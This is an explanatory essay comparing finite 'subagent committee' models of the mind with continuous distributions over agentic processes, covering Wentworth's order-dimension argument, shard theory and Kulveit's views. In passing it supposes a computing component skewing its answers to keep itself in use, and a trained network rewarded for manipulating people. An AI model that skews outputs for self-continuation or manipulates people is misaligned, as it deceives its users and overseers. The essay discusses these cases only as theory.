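# Finite subagent models and continuous models of internal decision-making

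## The question and the ideas it rests on

Finite subagent models and continuous models are two ways of explaining why a single mind can behave as if it had several incompatible goals. A finite subagent model divides the mind into a small number of parts, each with its own goals, and derives a person's behaviour from how those parts bargain, vote or block one another. A continuous model instead spreads weight over a range of overlapping tendencies, and what people call "a part of me" is only a region where much of that weight collects. Philosophers and psychologists have long used models of this kind to describe people, and some AI researchers now apply them to trained neural networks.

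Take Bob. He is a vegan who doesn't want to harm animals, and he is also a devoted son who thinks of himself as someone who keeps the household happy. On most days the two commitments never meet: veganism governs his shopping, and his family hardly comes into it. Then he goes home for Christmas and his mother puts a plate of roast chicken in front of him. If he eats it, he will feel guilty about the bird and perhaps send money to an animal charity in January. If he refuses, he will feel guilty about his mother and spend the rest of the visit being unusually helpful. (Bob comes from the sequel to *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, an essay on why conflicting preferences might do an agent some good.)

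### Bob as one agent

An agent here means a system whose behaviour is easier to predict if we credit it with beliefs and goals. People usually think of one another this way, and it usually works. Kaj Sotala's *Sequence introduction* (2019), which opens a long series of posts on multi-part models of the mind, calls the single agent a "leaky abstraction". This is a programming term for a simplification that hides the details of a system until those details cause something the simplification fails to predict.

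Bob can eat the chicken or refuse it. If he had phoned a week earlier, the whole family could have had a nut roast instead. A preference relation records which outcomes a person ranks at least as high as which others. *Preferences* (2006), the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's survey of the concept, focuses mainly on two properties of such relations. Completeness means that the relation covers every pair of outcomes, so Bob either ranks one above the other or counts them as equally good. Transitivity means, for example, that if he ranks the nut roast at least as high as refusing the chicken, and refusing at least as high as eating it, then he ranks the nut roast at least as high as eating the chicken.

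A utility function gives each option a number, so that preferred options get higher numbers and equally good options get the same one. A preference relation has a utility function only if it is complete and transitive, and with finitely many options those two properties guarantee one. On the single-agent account, Bob might assign 3 to the nut roast, 2 to refusing and 1 to eating, and he takes the best option on offer. Only the order of the numbers matters so far, so 300, 2 and 1 would describe the same choices.

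This account handles Bob's behaviour better than its critics sometimes allow. Guilt can be one of the outcomes he ranks, and the supermarket differs from the Christmas table because his mother isn't there. The account's problems come from the two properties. Suppose Bob can't say whether he would rather eat or refuse, and someone offers him ten pounds to eat. If he considered the options equally good, the money would persuade him to eat, assuming the offer didn't insult him. If he is still just as unable to say which he prefers, he has no ranking of the two options, not even as equals, and his preferences are incomplete.

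A gap like this can have several explanations. Bob may have a ranking that he hasn't worked out yet but could find with an hour's thought. He might instead be able to reach more than one ranking by thinking, and nothing about him today determines which. Or it could be that no amount of thinking would help, because a bird's life and a mother's feelings have no common measure.

Transitivity can fail too, typically when different considerations decide different comparisons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Schumm. A shopper compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with a red, a green and a blue ball, and in any pair of boxes only one colour makes a difference to her. She prefers the first box to the second because of the red balls, the second to the third because of the green, and the third to the first because of the blue. Her preferences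 form a cycle, so no assignment of numbers to the boxes can represent them.

### Bob as a few subagents

Gaps and circles are easier to explain if Bob's choices have more than one source. A subagent is a part of a system that we can usefully describe as having goals and acting on them. Suppose Bob has two. The vegan subagent ranks the nut roast first, refusing second and eating last. The family subagent also ranks the nut roast first, but prefers eating to refusing. Suppose also that Bob changes course only when neither subagent objects. Both would accept a switch to the nut roast from anything else, but one of them would object to any switch between eating and refusing, so Bob carries on with whichever he is already doing. Bob as a whole therefore has a gap in his preferences, even though each subagent's preferences are complete. *Why Subagents?* (John Wentworth, 2019) builds a general theorem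 on this observation.

Some divisions of labour inside a mind produce mere tools rather than subagents. *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking* gives the example of someone who differentiates a sum of two functions by handling each function separately and adding the results. The component that handles one function has no goal apart from the calculation. It would start to resemble a subagent if it skewed its answers to keep itself in use. The entry on subagents at the Alignment Forum, a site for AI alignment research, also allows for more passive "parts", which may be different sets of beliefs that a single system consults at different times.

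How agent-like a part is matters a great deal here, so it helps to have a weaker term than "subagent". An agentic process is any computation inside a system that pushes the system's behaviour towards some outcomes, whether or not the computation has clear boundaries. Every subagent involves agentic processes, but some agentic processes, such as a vague pull towards the gravy, are not agent-like enough to be called subagents.

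### Bob as a spread of tendencies

The third description starts from those vaguer pulls. A probability distribution assigns weights to possibilities that add up to one. Over a continuous range of possibilities, we can draw it as a curve. The total area under the curve is one, and a mode is one of its peaks.

Now place every tendency in Bob that bears on the dinner somewhere on a line from 0 to 1. A tendency at 0 responds only to his family, a tendency at 1 responds only to the animals, and those in between respond to both in proportion. If the two considerations are equally strong tonight, every tendency above 0.5 favours refusing. Suppose, finally, that a single tendency, drawn at random according to the weights, settles each dinner. (That is an assumption. One could also average all the tendencies, and the results would differ.)

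Suppose, for example, that 60% of the weight forms a narrow bell-shaped peak around 0.2, on the family side, and 40% forms a matching peak around 0.8, each with a standard deviation of 0.1. Bob then refuses the chicken at about 40% of such dinners. A list of two subagents gives the same figure if the vegan one is in charge 40% of the time. But a single broad peak centred on 0.45, with a standard deviation of 0.2, also gives that figure, even though most of its tendencies are mixtures and it has no separate subagents to count.

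The three versions of Bob can behave differently when the stakes change. Suppose that one year refusing would hurt Bob's mother 50% more than before. A tendency now favours refusing only if it is above 0.6. The Bob with two peaks still refuses about 39% of the time, since hardly any of his weight lies between 0.5 and 0.6. The Bob with one hump drops to about 23%. The Bob with two fixed subagents stays at 40%, too close to the two-peaked Bob for anyone to tell them apart over a lifetime of Christmases. For most purposes, a distribution with narrow, well-separated modes can be treated as a finite list of subagents. The interesting differences between the finite and continuous models arise for minds whose weight lies between such modes.

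### Fit, mechanism and usefulness

Someone who says that Bob "has parts" may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one can be poor evidence for the others.

The most modest claim is that a model with parts reproduces what Bob does. Many economists interpret preferences in general this way, as patterns in choices. Gul and Pesendorfer, two defenders of this behaviourist view quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, say that standard economics doesn't address mental processes. Wentworth's theorem is a result of this modest kind. It shows that a committee could have produced certain patterns of preference, but not whether anything like a committee did.

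Wentworth also makes a claim about mechanism, meaning what goes on inside Bob's head. He imagines an AI that calculates a person's preferences from a scan of their complete neural wiring, and asks whether it would find one general-purpose optimiser or several separate ones negotiating with each other. He writes that probably neither picture is complete, but he would bet that the second is much closer to reality. The bet is reasonable, but the theorem gives it very little support, because a single undivided mechanism could produce the same choices.

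Under a rival account of the mechanism, both the list and the spread start from a mistaken assumption. The psychologists Payne, Bettman and Johnson held that people construct their overall preferences when someone asks for them, under the influence of context and wording. If so, Bob's "vegan side" and "family side" may often be reasons he supplies afterwards.

The remaining claim is that thinking in parts helps. Sotala (2022), in *My current take on Internal Family Systems “parts”*, separates this claim from the question of what mechanism underlies parts. Internal Family Systems is a form of psychotherapy in which clients talk to their "parts" as if to separate people. One of its case studies features a "confuser" part that distracts a client from unpleasant thoughts. Sotala doubts that the client's brain contains a being with a plan to confuse anyone. He guesses that confusion once happened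 to relieve some discomfort, and that a learning process in the brain then reinforced it. He takes parts to be clusters of beliefs, emotions and values that become active at different times. But he thinks the therapy works better when clients treat the parts as real. A client who shows compassion to a lonely "six-year-old" adds an experience of being cared for to the old memory, and the rule the client formed from that memory can then change.

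Sotala offers this as an interpretation based on therapy and his own experience, and a controlled trial might not support it. Even a successful trial would show only that the exercise works, which is little evidence of how many subagents the client has. Nor does a model's accuracy make it useful, since a perfectly accurate map of Bob's neurons might not help him at dinner.

Some philosophers would object that I have drawn the line between fit and mechanism too sharply.

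The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Don Ross a functionalist view on which preferences are real if our best explanations of behaviour need them. On this view, if a committee model predicted Bob's choices better than every alternative, and kept doing so in new situations, its parts would be real to some degree. This weakens the distinction but doesn't remove it, because the committee model would still have to predict better than its rivals, and at an ordinary Christmas dinner it predicts only as well as they do.

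### Where the two pictures come from

The idea of a divided mind goes back to ancient times. Plato split the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, and compared conflict within a person to conflict among the citizens of a state. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky used many more, smaller parts. In the *Prologue* to *The Society of Mind* (1986), he tried to build a mind from "agents" that are each mindless. Drinking a cup of tea takes agents for grasping, balancing, thirst and moving, none of which deals with the others' work. Although Minsky called them agents, most of these are at best agentic processes.

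Minsky's agents do come into conflict, though. *Society of Mind* (2015), a set of MIT Media Lab lecture slides on the book, includes his example of a professor in whom Work is losing to Sleep and gets its way by arousing Anger. The slides also give his principle of noncompromise, which holds that the longer an agent's subordinates remain in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its own competitors.

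Much of the recent discussion took place on LessWrong, an internet forum about reasoning and AI, whose *Subagents* index page lists posts going back to 2008. Sotala began his series there in January 2019, drawing on neuroscience, psychotherapy and meditation. Wentworth reached subagents from decision theory that August. Quintin Pope, one of the founders of shard theory (an account of how learning shapes values), proposed the continuous alternative in 2022. In a comment on the announcement of a new research group, Pope agreed that a learning system is internally like an ecosystem, but suggested a continuous distribution over possible internal agents instead of a finite list.

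The pictures have since begun to share some mathematics. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, a 2026 conference paper, treats each hidden subagent of an AI model as a probability distribution. This still differs from Pope's distribution over subagents.

### What is at issue

The question is whether a divided mind is better understood as a finite set of parts or as a continuous range of tendencies, and whether the answer has any consequences. In Bob's case, it might matter in three places.

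One of these ideas is consistency. A money pump is a series of trades that a person accepts one by one, ending up with what he started with but less money. If Bob has two subagents that each hold a veto, he will turn down any trade that either of them dislikes. If he instead draws a new tendency for each offer, he may pay to swap the chicken for the vegetables and, a minute later, pay to swap back.

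Another idea is stability: whether Bob will have the same preferences in ten years, and whether anything inside him is working to change them. When subagents can veto each other, a stalemate can last indefinitely unless they find a change that suits both. In a model with a continuous spread, Bob's preferences can drift a little every Christmas, so that he gradually stops being a vegan.

Sotala treats weakness of will as a disagreement among subagents about what to do. Bob's guilt is easy to explain on that view, because it comes from the subagent that lost. A defender of the continuous model has to explain the guilt without a losing subagent, and to say what a disagreement is when nobody can count the parties to it.

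## A finite committee of subagents

At the Christmas table, Bob kept doing whatever he was already doing because one of his two subagents would have objected to any switch. In *Why Subagents?*, Wentworth extends this veto rule well beyond such cases, arguing that a committee of subagents with vetoes could have produced any consistent set of preferences, even one with gaps. His argument is the strongest formal case for describing a mind as a finite set of parts.

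Wentworth starts from coherence theorems, which people often cite to justify treating a system as a single agent. Roughly, these theorems state that a system either maximises some utility function or wastes resources. He points out that a system with gaps in its preferences can avoid wasting resources without maximising any utility function.

### The pizza eater

Someone can have one of four pizzas: plain cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, or pepperoni and mushroom. He likes either topping better than none, and both better than one. If he has the pepperoni pizza, he won't swap it for the mushroom one, or vice versa.

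No utility function describes him. If pepperoni had the higher utility, he would give up a mushroom pizza to get it, and he doesn't. The same goes for mushroom. The two utilities can't be equal either, because then he would swap back and forth as long as swapping was free.

We can still number the pizzas with what Wentworth defines as a "weak" utility function, which guarantees only that when the eater prefers one pizza to another, the preferred one has the higher number. For example, cheese could be 0, pepperoni 1, mushroom 2 and both toppings 3, or the numbers for pepperoni and mushroom could be swapped. Wentworth finds this unsatisfactory because it treats the missing preference as a fact about the eater that nobody has discovered yet, even though we can already observe the eater refusing to switch between pepperoni and mushroom.

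His preferences can be drawn as a graph, with an arrow from each pizza to every pizza he would accept in exchange for it. Three arrows leave cheese, and one runs from each single-topping pizza to the pizza with both toppings. No chain of arrows leads back to where it began, so the preferences contain no cycle. Wentworth calls such preferences consistent, since people with cyclic preferences will pay for a series of trades that returns them to where they started.

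Two subagents are enough to reproduce the eater's behaviour. One cares only about pepperoni and the other only about mushrooms:

| Pizza | Pepperoni member | Mushroom member |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose they form a unanimity committee, which accepts a change only if it makes no member worse off. The committee accepts a swap from cheese to pepperoni because one member gains and the other doesn't mind. The pepperoni member blocks a swap from pepperoni to mushroom, and the mushroom member blocks the swap back. Of the twelve possible swaps, the committee accepts the five that the eater accepts and refuses the other seven.

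### Counting the members

To generalize this example, Wentworth uses order dimension, a concept from Dushnik and Miller's study of rankings that leave some pairs unranked, *Partially Ordered Sets* (1941). The order dimension of such a ranking is the smallest number of complete rankings whose unanimous agreement reproduces it. The incomplete ranking places one option above another when all the complete rankings do, and leaves the pair unranked when they disagree.

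For the four pizzas, two complete rankings will do. From worst to best, they are:

- cheese, mushroom, pepperoni, both
- cheese, pepperoni, mushroom, both

Four pizzas make six pairs. The two rankings agree on five of them, placing cheese below each of the other three and each single topping below both toppings together. They disagree on the sixth, pepperoni against mushroom, which is the eater's gap. A single ranking would have to put one of those two above the other, so one ranking isn't enough and the order dimension is 2.

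These rankings differ slightly from the members in the table, who had ties. The pepperoni member was indifferent between a mushroom pizza and a plain one, whereas the first ranking puts pepperoni first and uses mushrooms to break ties. Candeal (2024), in *Finite multi-utility representable preferences and Pareto orderings*, uses this method in general. Each member settles its ties by consulting the next member's utilities, and the committee's decisions stay the same. So even in this small example, two different pairs of subagents fit all of the eater's choices.

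Dushnik and Miller also proved that every incomplete ranking has an order dimension, and their proof can be read as a method for building a committee. By an earlier theorem of Szpilrajn's, for any unranked pair of options there is a complete ranking that keeps all the existing preferences and puts the first option above the second, and another that keeps them and puts the second above the first. The committee includes both rankings for every unranked pair. Its members therefore agree on every original preference, and at least two of them disagree about each unranked pair. If there are finitely many options, there are finitely many unranked pairs, so the committee is finite.

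The recipe usually gives the committee far more members than it needs. Suppose the kitchen adds onion and sells six pizzas, three with one topping and three with two, to a man who will swap only if he keeps every topping he already has. Nine of the fifteen pairs are unranked, so the recipe creates eighteen members, although three would be enough, one for each topping.

Two members would not be enough. He won't swap pepperoni for mushroom-and-onion, so some member must rank pepperoni higher, and he won't swap mushroom for pepperoni-and-onion, so some member must rank mushroom higher. These can't be the same member, because every member ranks mushroom-and-onion above mushroom and pepperoni-and-onion above pepperoni, so a member with both preferences would have to rank pepperoni above itself. The same argument applies to the third pair, onion and pepperoni-and-mushroom, so each pair needs its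 own member. Candeal works through the same six-option order in abstract symbols. With toppings in place of the symbols, his three rankings belong to a pepperoni lover, an onion lover and a mushroom lover.

Dushnik and Miller used this construction to show that every number is the dimension of some ranking. With twenty toppings, for instance, there are forty pizzas that have either one topping or all but one, and the man's committee needs twenty members to choose among them.

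However, according to the Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Dimension of a partially ordered set*, Hiraguchi proved that the dimension is never larger than the size of the largest set of options in which every pair is unranked. This limit is often far above the actual dimension. For example, there are 101 possible pizzas with exactly a hundred pieces of topping divided between pepperoni and mushroom. The man with one member for each topping can't rank any of these pizzas against any other, but two members still account for all his choices. Similarly, Bob could be unable to rank a thousand different dinners against each other and still consist of two subagents.

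### Markets and hidden state

So far preferences have depended only on the options, but often they also depend on how someone got to where they are. Wentworth imagines a traveller who prefers New York to Boston after coming from Washington, but Boston to New York after coming from Philadelphia. This looks like a contradiction if we describe the traveller only by the city he is in. Wentworth therefore divides New York into two states, one for each route. They look identical from outside but differ in hidden state, an internal variable that the system's own choices can change. Once we have divided the states finely enough, preferences between them no longer depend on the route, and we can build a committee as before.

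The traveller can't go directly from one of these New Yorks to the other, so he has no preference between them. This is why Wentworth needs incomplete preferences to handle path dependence.

His main example is a financial market. Suppose it has two traders. Ann keeps three quarters of her wealth in gold and the rest in wheat, and Ben does the opposite. When each has £100, the market as a whole holds £100 of gold and £100 of wheat. Over the next few years, Ann gains at Ben's expense until she has £150 and he has £50. The market now holds £125 of gold and £75 of wheat, even if prices are back where they started. Anyone who looked only at prices and total wealth would conclude that the market had come to prefer gold.

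The hidden variable is the distribution of wealth. The market has no preference between one distribution and another, because Ben would refuse to give Ann £50 and Ann would refuse to give it back. Under the unanimity rule, they trade only when neither loses by it. An outsider who wants to buy gold could get it from Ann, Ben or both. On Wentworth's account, the market accepts the deal if at least one way of sharing it between them leaves neither worse off.

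Wentworth claims that a market has no utility function in general, but there are exceptions. If Ann and Ben both kept half their wealth in gold, it wouldn't matter who was richer, and a single utility function could represent the pair.

The market is a persuasive example partly because nobody doubts that traders exist. Hidden state needs more care when we apply it to minds, because it can make almost anyone look consistent. Suppose a man pays to swap an apple for a banana, then the banana for a cherry, and then the cherry for an apple. He has the same fruit he started with, so his choices look circular. But if we count his memory of the trades as part of his state, he never returned to where he began. We can measure Ann's wealth before she makes her next trade. Anyone who explains a person's choices by hidden state should be able to point to something comparable. Otherwise the theorem will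 fit every possible person, and we will learn nothing from it about any of them.

### Testing the premises

The argument assumes that the preferences contain no cycle, that the system keeps what it has when two options are unranked, that the number of options is finite, and that there is no uncertainty.

The assumption that there are no cycles is necessary. A unanimity committee can't produce a cycle, because no member's utility falls at any step, so if the committee returns to where it started, no member's utility can have risen either. Wentworth expects real systems to avoid cycles because evolution and competition select against waste, though they don't select for or against path-dependent preferences in themselves. The assumption is therefore a reasonable approximation, and Wentworth hypothesises only that people's behaviour approximates a committee's in most situations.

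Still, the woman choosing between boxes of Christmas ornaments did have a cycle, and she also seemed to be weighing several considerations. Parts that vote by majority can easily produce cycles. If three members rank three options ABC, BCA and CAB, two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. So an absence of cycles is better evidence that parts have a veto than that there are parts at all.

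Bewley (2002), in *Knightian decision theory. Part I*, first circulated in 1986, assumes that people keep what they have when they can't rank the alternatives. He calls this assumption inertia and thinks it is crucial to any theory of incomplete preferences. He defends it as compatible with rationality but adds that rationality doesn't require it. Without inertia, he says, choices between unranked options would be arbitrary, which can leave a person open to a money pump.

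Inertia has some support as a description of people. Masatlioglu and Ok (2005) built a theory of choice around inertia in *Rational choice with status quo bias* because experiments kept finding that people's current situation affects what they choose.

But inertia can't settle a choice between two options when the agent has neither. A man who walks into a restaurant has no pizza yet, and both members would prefer either topping to nothing. The committee doesn't determine which one he orders, so something else must, perhaps habit or the order of the menu. Members who keep blocking each other also have a reason to strike deals, and in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) Wentworth and David Lorell argued that such deals would tend to fill in the gaps in the committee's preferences.

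Wentworth notes that the committee may need infinitely many members when there are infinitely many options. In Candeal's example, again translated into pizzas, the list of toppings is endless, and the menu consists of pizzas that have either one topping or all but one. Each topping creates a gap between the pizza that has only that topping and the pizza that has everything else. By the argument about loops, every such gap needs its own member, so the committee must be infinite, and one member for each topping is enough.

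Infinitely many options don't always cause this trouble. If the amounts of pepperoni and mushroom vary continuously, there are infinitely many pizzas, but two members are still enough. Continuous amounts can cause a different problem, though: a member may have a clear ranking but no utility function. Candeal's example is a ranking that goes by the first quantity and uses the second only to break ties. If someone ranked pizzas this way, by pepperoni and then by mushroom, no assignment of numbers could represent his ranking.

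This assumption seems harmless for humans, who face only finitely many choices in a lifetime, but it doesn't guarantee a small committee. Forty options can require twenty subagents, while people who talk about subagents usually mean a handful. If a few subagents are enough for a person, that is because people care about only a few things, which doesn't follow from the theorem.

The committee so far can only compare outcomes that are certain, which is a much more serious restriction. Bob, for example, doesn't know how upset his mother will be. Wentworth conjectures that a consistent system facing uncertainty would look like a committee whose members each weigh outcomes by their probability, but he describes this as a wide-open problem. Uncertainty also makes the number of members easier to test, because choices between gambles provide information that choices between pizzas don't.

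### From choices to brains

Suppose all four assumptions hold. The theorem still describes only what a system does.

A single rule describes the behaviour of the man with the three toppings: he never gives up a topping he already has. A simple program could follow that rule by checking the toppings one after another, without containing any goals or subagents that negotiate. Under the theorem, its committee has one member per topping, so it grows from two members to twenty when the program is offered twenty toppings instead of two, though the program hasn't changed. The order dimension is the size of the smallest committee that could produce the behaviour, not a count of anything inside the program.

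Economists have run into the same ambiguity in people. Mandler (2004) writes in *Status quo maintenance reconsidered* that behavioural economists usually explain people's attachment to what they have by letting preferences change with possessions, which in effect treats one person with different possessions as several agents. He argues that a single set of unchanging preferences can explain it too. In *Economics without Preferences* he describes people who are "of several minds" about a trade-off because the goods don't provide different amounts of the same benefit, and a person can be in that position without containing several agents.

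Bewley offers another way to get a veto without subagents. His decision maker is one person who is unsure of the odds and so holds a set of probability estimates. He changes course only if the change looks better on every estimate. This is a unanimity rule over probability estimates rather than over subagents with their own preferences.

A defender of subagents could argue that natural selection against waste might favour committees, even though other designs can behave just as well. If a brain consists of parts with vetoes, a mutation that changes one part's preferences still leaves the whole free of cycles, whereas a similar change to an undivided brain could easily introduce one. This argument is plausible, but it assumes that mutations don't change the veto rule. A mutation that replaced the vetoes with majority voting could reintroduce cycles. The topping rule also shows that an undivided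 mechanism can be very simple.

Wentworth's bet that a brain scan would find several optimisers therefore needs evidence from outside the theorem, such as the effects of selective damage. If the pizza eater has separate members, disabling the pepperoni member should make him willing to swap pepperoni for mushroom but still unwilling to swap back. He should also start giving away the pepperoni from a pizza with both. There is no particular reason to expect this pattern from a fault in a single rule. Finding it in somebody's actual goals would be much stronger evidence than another consistent set of choices.

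### When a veto is too strong

A veto explains why people stay put. It fits Bob at the table fairly well, and perhaps anyone who refuses on principle to trade lives against money, but it fits people who go back and forth much less well.

A smoker might give up in January, start again in March and give up again in June, even though some part of him objected each time. A committee that required unanimity would have blocked both quitting and restarting, so he would have kept smoking throughout. One reader raised a similar worry in the comments on Wentworth's essay, suggesting that people who often act against their own better judgement look more like groups of subagents in a tug-of-war, and that a majority might well decide what gets their attention.

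In a comment on Wentworth's essay, Sotala said that unanimity need not be literal. In some situations, a few subagents are strong enough to block a particular decision. If you ignore the subagents that are too weak to matter or don't care, the rest look like a committee in which everyone must agree. He admitted that this gets "a little handwavy and metaphorical", and added that the concept of a subagent does too.

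This helps explain the smoker's behavior: in January his craving was too weak to stop him from quitting, but by March it was strong enough to overrule the part that wanted him to quit. The explanation is only as good as our means of measuring each part's strength before he decides, because otherwise calling a part "strong" just means that it prevailed.

The reply also gives up some of the theorem. Wentworth's committee has fixed members, each with a permanent veto. If members gain and lose their vetoes from month to month, the smoker can keep buying cigarettes and throwing them away all year, and no fixed committee that ranks only smoking and not smoking will reproduce his behavior. We could treat the strengths as hidden state, like Ann's and Ben's wealth, but then we would need to explain how they change.

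Cravings also vary in strength, while a veto is all-or-nothing. A craving might be strong enough to stop him throwing away a full packet, but not a packet with one cigarette left. Weaker cravings might only slow him down on the way to the bin, and it's hard to say how weak a craving has to be before it should no longer count as a subagent.

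## A continuous distribution over agentic processes

In Quintin Pope's continuous picture, even the weakest tendency has some weight in the distribution, so there is no need to decide how weak a craving has to be before it stops counting as a subagent. Pope thinks the picture applies to people, but he argued for it using artificial neural networks. A neural network uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn inputs into outputs. The parameters are usually arranged in layers, and each layer processes the output of the previous one.

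### From one network to many agents

Pope begins with a three-layer network that learns by reinforcement. The network tries out actions, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters to make well-rewarded actions more likely. People would normally call this one agent with three layers. Pope says that we could just as well call it three agents passing messages to one another, or draw the boundaries anywhere else, as long as every parameter ends up in exactly one group. The grouping wouldn't change the training, because the algorithm calculates each parameter's adjustment from the reward and from that parameter's effect on the chance of the action.

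This is correct, but it proves very little. Ten parameters can be divided into groups in 115,975 ways, and training is the same under all of them. The same is true of a program that fits a straight line to house prices, which nobody regards as a collection of agents. If every division is equally allowed, the network gives us no more reason to count three agents than one or ten.

Pope argues that specialisation gives us a reason to prefer some boundaries over others. Suppose the network earns rewards for manipulating people, for solving maths problems and for helping people, and each layer can do only one of these. Suppose also that credit assignment is perfect, meaning that training adjusts only the layer responsible for earning each reward. Training can give a layer values only by changing its parameters. Rewards for maths never change the helping layer, so that layer won't come to care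 about maths. Pope concludes that the network's behaviour is a consensus among components with quite different values.

Dividing the network by layers now makes more sense than dividing it at random, because each layer has its own training history. But a separate history doesn't give a layer a goal. The maths layer could be like the component that differentiates one half of a sum, which does its task well but has no preference about whether anyone does maths. The separate histories imply only that the layers push behaviour in different directions, which makes them agentic processes. This idealised network also has exactly three parts, so if anything it supports a finite list.

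Pope arrives at a continuous model by relaxing the assumptions. Explaining fractions to a worried child is both maths and help, and flattery can be both help and manipulation, so rewarded behaviours differ by degree. Credit assignment is also noisy, so a reward for maths will change parameters used mostly for helping. Pope therefore thinks a real network has something like a continuous distribution over possible internal agents, each with its own values.

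However, parts can overlap without forming a continuum. Suppose 70% of the changes to some parameter came from maths rewards, 20% from helping and 10% from manipulation. That parameter belongs to three parts to different degrees, but there are still only three parts. Because the proportions can vary continuously, whether we describe the system as finite or continuous depends on whether we are counting the parts or describing how they mix.

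A network also has finitely many parameters, just as a brain has finitely many neurons, so neither contains a continuum of parts. But the number of subsets of a million parameters has over 300,000 digits, and at that scale a smooth curve can be a harmless approximation. Engineers treat water as a continuous fluid, although it consists of molecules, because this makes its behaviour easier to predict. A continuous model of a mind is justified only if it does the same for the mind's behaviour.

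### What a shard is

Pope calls the dense regions of the distribution "shards", a term from shard theory, which he developed with Alex Turner. They assume that most of the cortex starts with more or less random local wiring, that the brain constantly learns to predict what happens next, and that a fairly simple inborn reward system strengthens whatever computations led to a reward.

Their main example is a baby whose genes supply a circuit that rewards the taste of sugar when she is hungry. She happens to sip from a pouch of apple juice, and the reward strengthens the computations that led her to do it. At first these computations are little more than a reflex to reach for a pouch in front of her. Once she has a rough mental model of the room, she can learn to turn round for a pouch behind her. Later she learns to plan, and these computations favour plans she expects to end in juice.

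Together they make up her juice shard. In general, a shard is a set of computations, shaped by similar past rewards, that influences decisions in certain contexts. The baby's shard is about juice rather than reward because she was thinking about juice when the reward came. Pope and Turner expect a shard to be strongest in situations like the ones in which it formed. They use this to explain why people avoid the sweets aisle, since being there activates the sweet shard far more than thinking about it does. It would also explain why Bob finds veganism much easier in a supermarket than in his mother's dining room.

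Shards are much simpler than the subagents in the previous models. Pope and Turner write that shards don't have their own world models or mental workspaces, and estimate that most are optimisers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is. Some shards can plan, but many are closer to the baby's first reflex.

Pope and Turner describe a shard as a collection of smaller "subshards", which needn't all steer towards the same future. For example, one subshard of Bob's family shard might favour outcomes in which everyone at the table is happy, while another favours outcomes in which his mother is proud of him.

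This is a problem for defining a shard as a dense region. Bob's wish for a happy table and his wish for his mother's pride have similar histories, so they belong to one shard, but they aim at different things and could lie far apart in a space of goals. Now suppose Bob avoids chicken partly because he pities chickens and partly because an undercooked one once made him ill. These aversions have different histories but favour the same action, so they might lie very close together. Counting Bob's shards by history can therefore give a different number than counting them by density. In late 2022, shard theorists had no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for finding one in a network.

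### Density depends on the scale

Pope doesn't specify what the points of the distribution are, what its weight measures, or how far apart any two points are. We need to know all three to say where the distribution is dense.

The missing distance matters because the dense regions depend on how positions are numbered. Suppose Bob's weight is spread evenly along the line from 0 (family) to 1 (animals), so he has no dense regions. If we replace every position with its square, 0.5 becomes 0.25 and the ends stay where they are. Bob and the order of his tendencies haven't changed, but half his weight now lies in the bottom quarter of the line, so he seems to have a family shard. If we used square roots instead, he would seem to have an animal shard.

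Narrow peaks depend less on the choice of scale. If Bob has one around 0.2 and another around 0.8, he will have two clumps on any scale that doesn't stretch part of the line enormously. So the idea of a dense region works best for minds that a list of subagents would describe well anyway, and worst for the spread-out minds that a list can't describe.

Training could supply a scale if we placed each parameter in a triangle whose corners are the three tasks, according to how much of its change came from each. The parameter with 70% of its changes from maths would sit fairly near the maths corner. This gives us a space, a distance and a weight, which is the number of parameters in each area. But the result is a distribution over parameters rather than agentic processes. A single parameter doesn't have a goal, and it may push behaviour in opposite directions in different situations.

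### Kulveit's "agenty" parts

Jan Kulveit, a co-founder of the research group whose announcement had prompted Pope's proposal, replied that shards were basically what he had already called "agenty" parts. His best guess about how minds work, in *Multi-agent predictive minds and AI alignment* (2018), was that the brain constantly predicts its sensory inputs and contains subprograms that each track some variable, such as hunger or social status. In this model, a subprogram "predicts" a desirable state of its variable, and when the prediction fails, the error creates a need to act.

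A prediction can work as a goal in this way if the brain does not revise it. Kulveit gives the example of body temperature in AXRP's 2024 podcast interview *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*. The brain keeps expecting the body to be warm, so when the body is cold, the person has to do something to warm it. With experience, the person also comes to expect to be wearing a sweater outdoors, and this expectation makes them pick one up on the way out.

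Kulveit used "agenty" to mean that the intentional stance describes a part well, in an information-theoretic sense. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting something by crediting it with beliefs and goals. Describing a part well in this sense presumably means summarizing it efficiently. For example, "Part of Bob wants to please his mother" is much shorter than a list of everything he does for her at Christmas, and we could reconstruct much of the list from it. Summaries vary in efficiency, so parts vary in how agenty they are, and Kulveit pointed out that fluid boundaries and continuity follow naturally. In a discussion of *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), he endorsed a similar test for groups, under which a corporation would often count as an agent and a random crowd probably wouldn't.

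He also thought that Pope might underestimate how much evolution had built on older control systems, which often work through chemicals in the blood. If so, some dense regions, such as the one around hunger, could exist in almost everyone regardless of upbringing.

Kulveit's reply removes much of the contrast between the two pictures. Two hills with a valley between them can be counted even if nobody can say exactly where one stops and the other begins, and subagents with blurry boundaries can be counted in the same way. Someone who believes in subagents can therefore accept everything Pope says about partial specialisation and noisy credit assignment. Counting would be hopeless only where the distribution is a gentle slope with no valleys, and how much of Bob is like that is an empirical question.

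### What the weights could mean

We can make this more precise by giving each agentic process a utility function. The distribution then becomes a probability measure over utility functions. It assigns a weight to each set of functions, and the set of all functions has weight one. A finite list of subagents is the special case in which all the weight is on a finite number of functions. In Bob's case, with the stakes equal, a tendency at position *x* gives refusing the chicken a utility of *x* and eating it a utility of 1 − *x*.

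Pope and Turner would object to this because they distinguish shards, which push for or against options in particular contexts, from utility functions, which grade options the same way in every context. We can partly answer this objection by letting the measure vary with the context, so that Bob has one measure for the supermarket and another for Christmas.

That still leaves open what the weights measure. A tendency's weight could be its chance of controlling Bob's next action, its share of influence over every action, or the probability that it represents what Bob really values. To see how much this matters, suppose his mother also offers him roast potatoes in chicken gravy, a compromise with a utility of 0.7 for every tendency.

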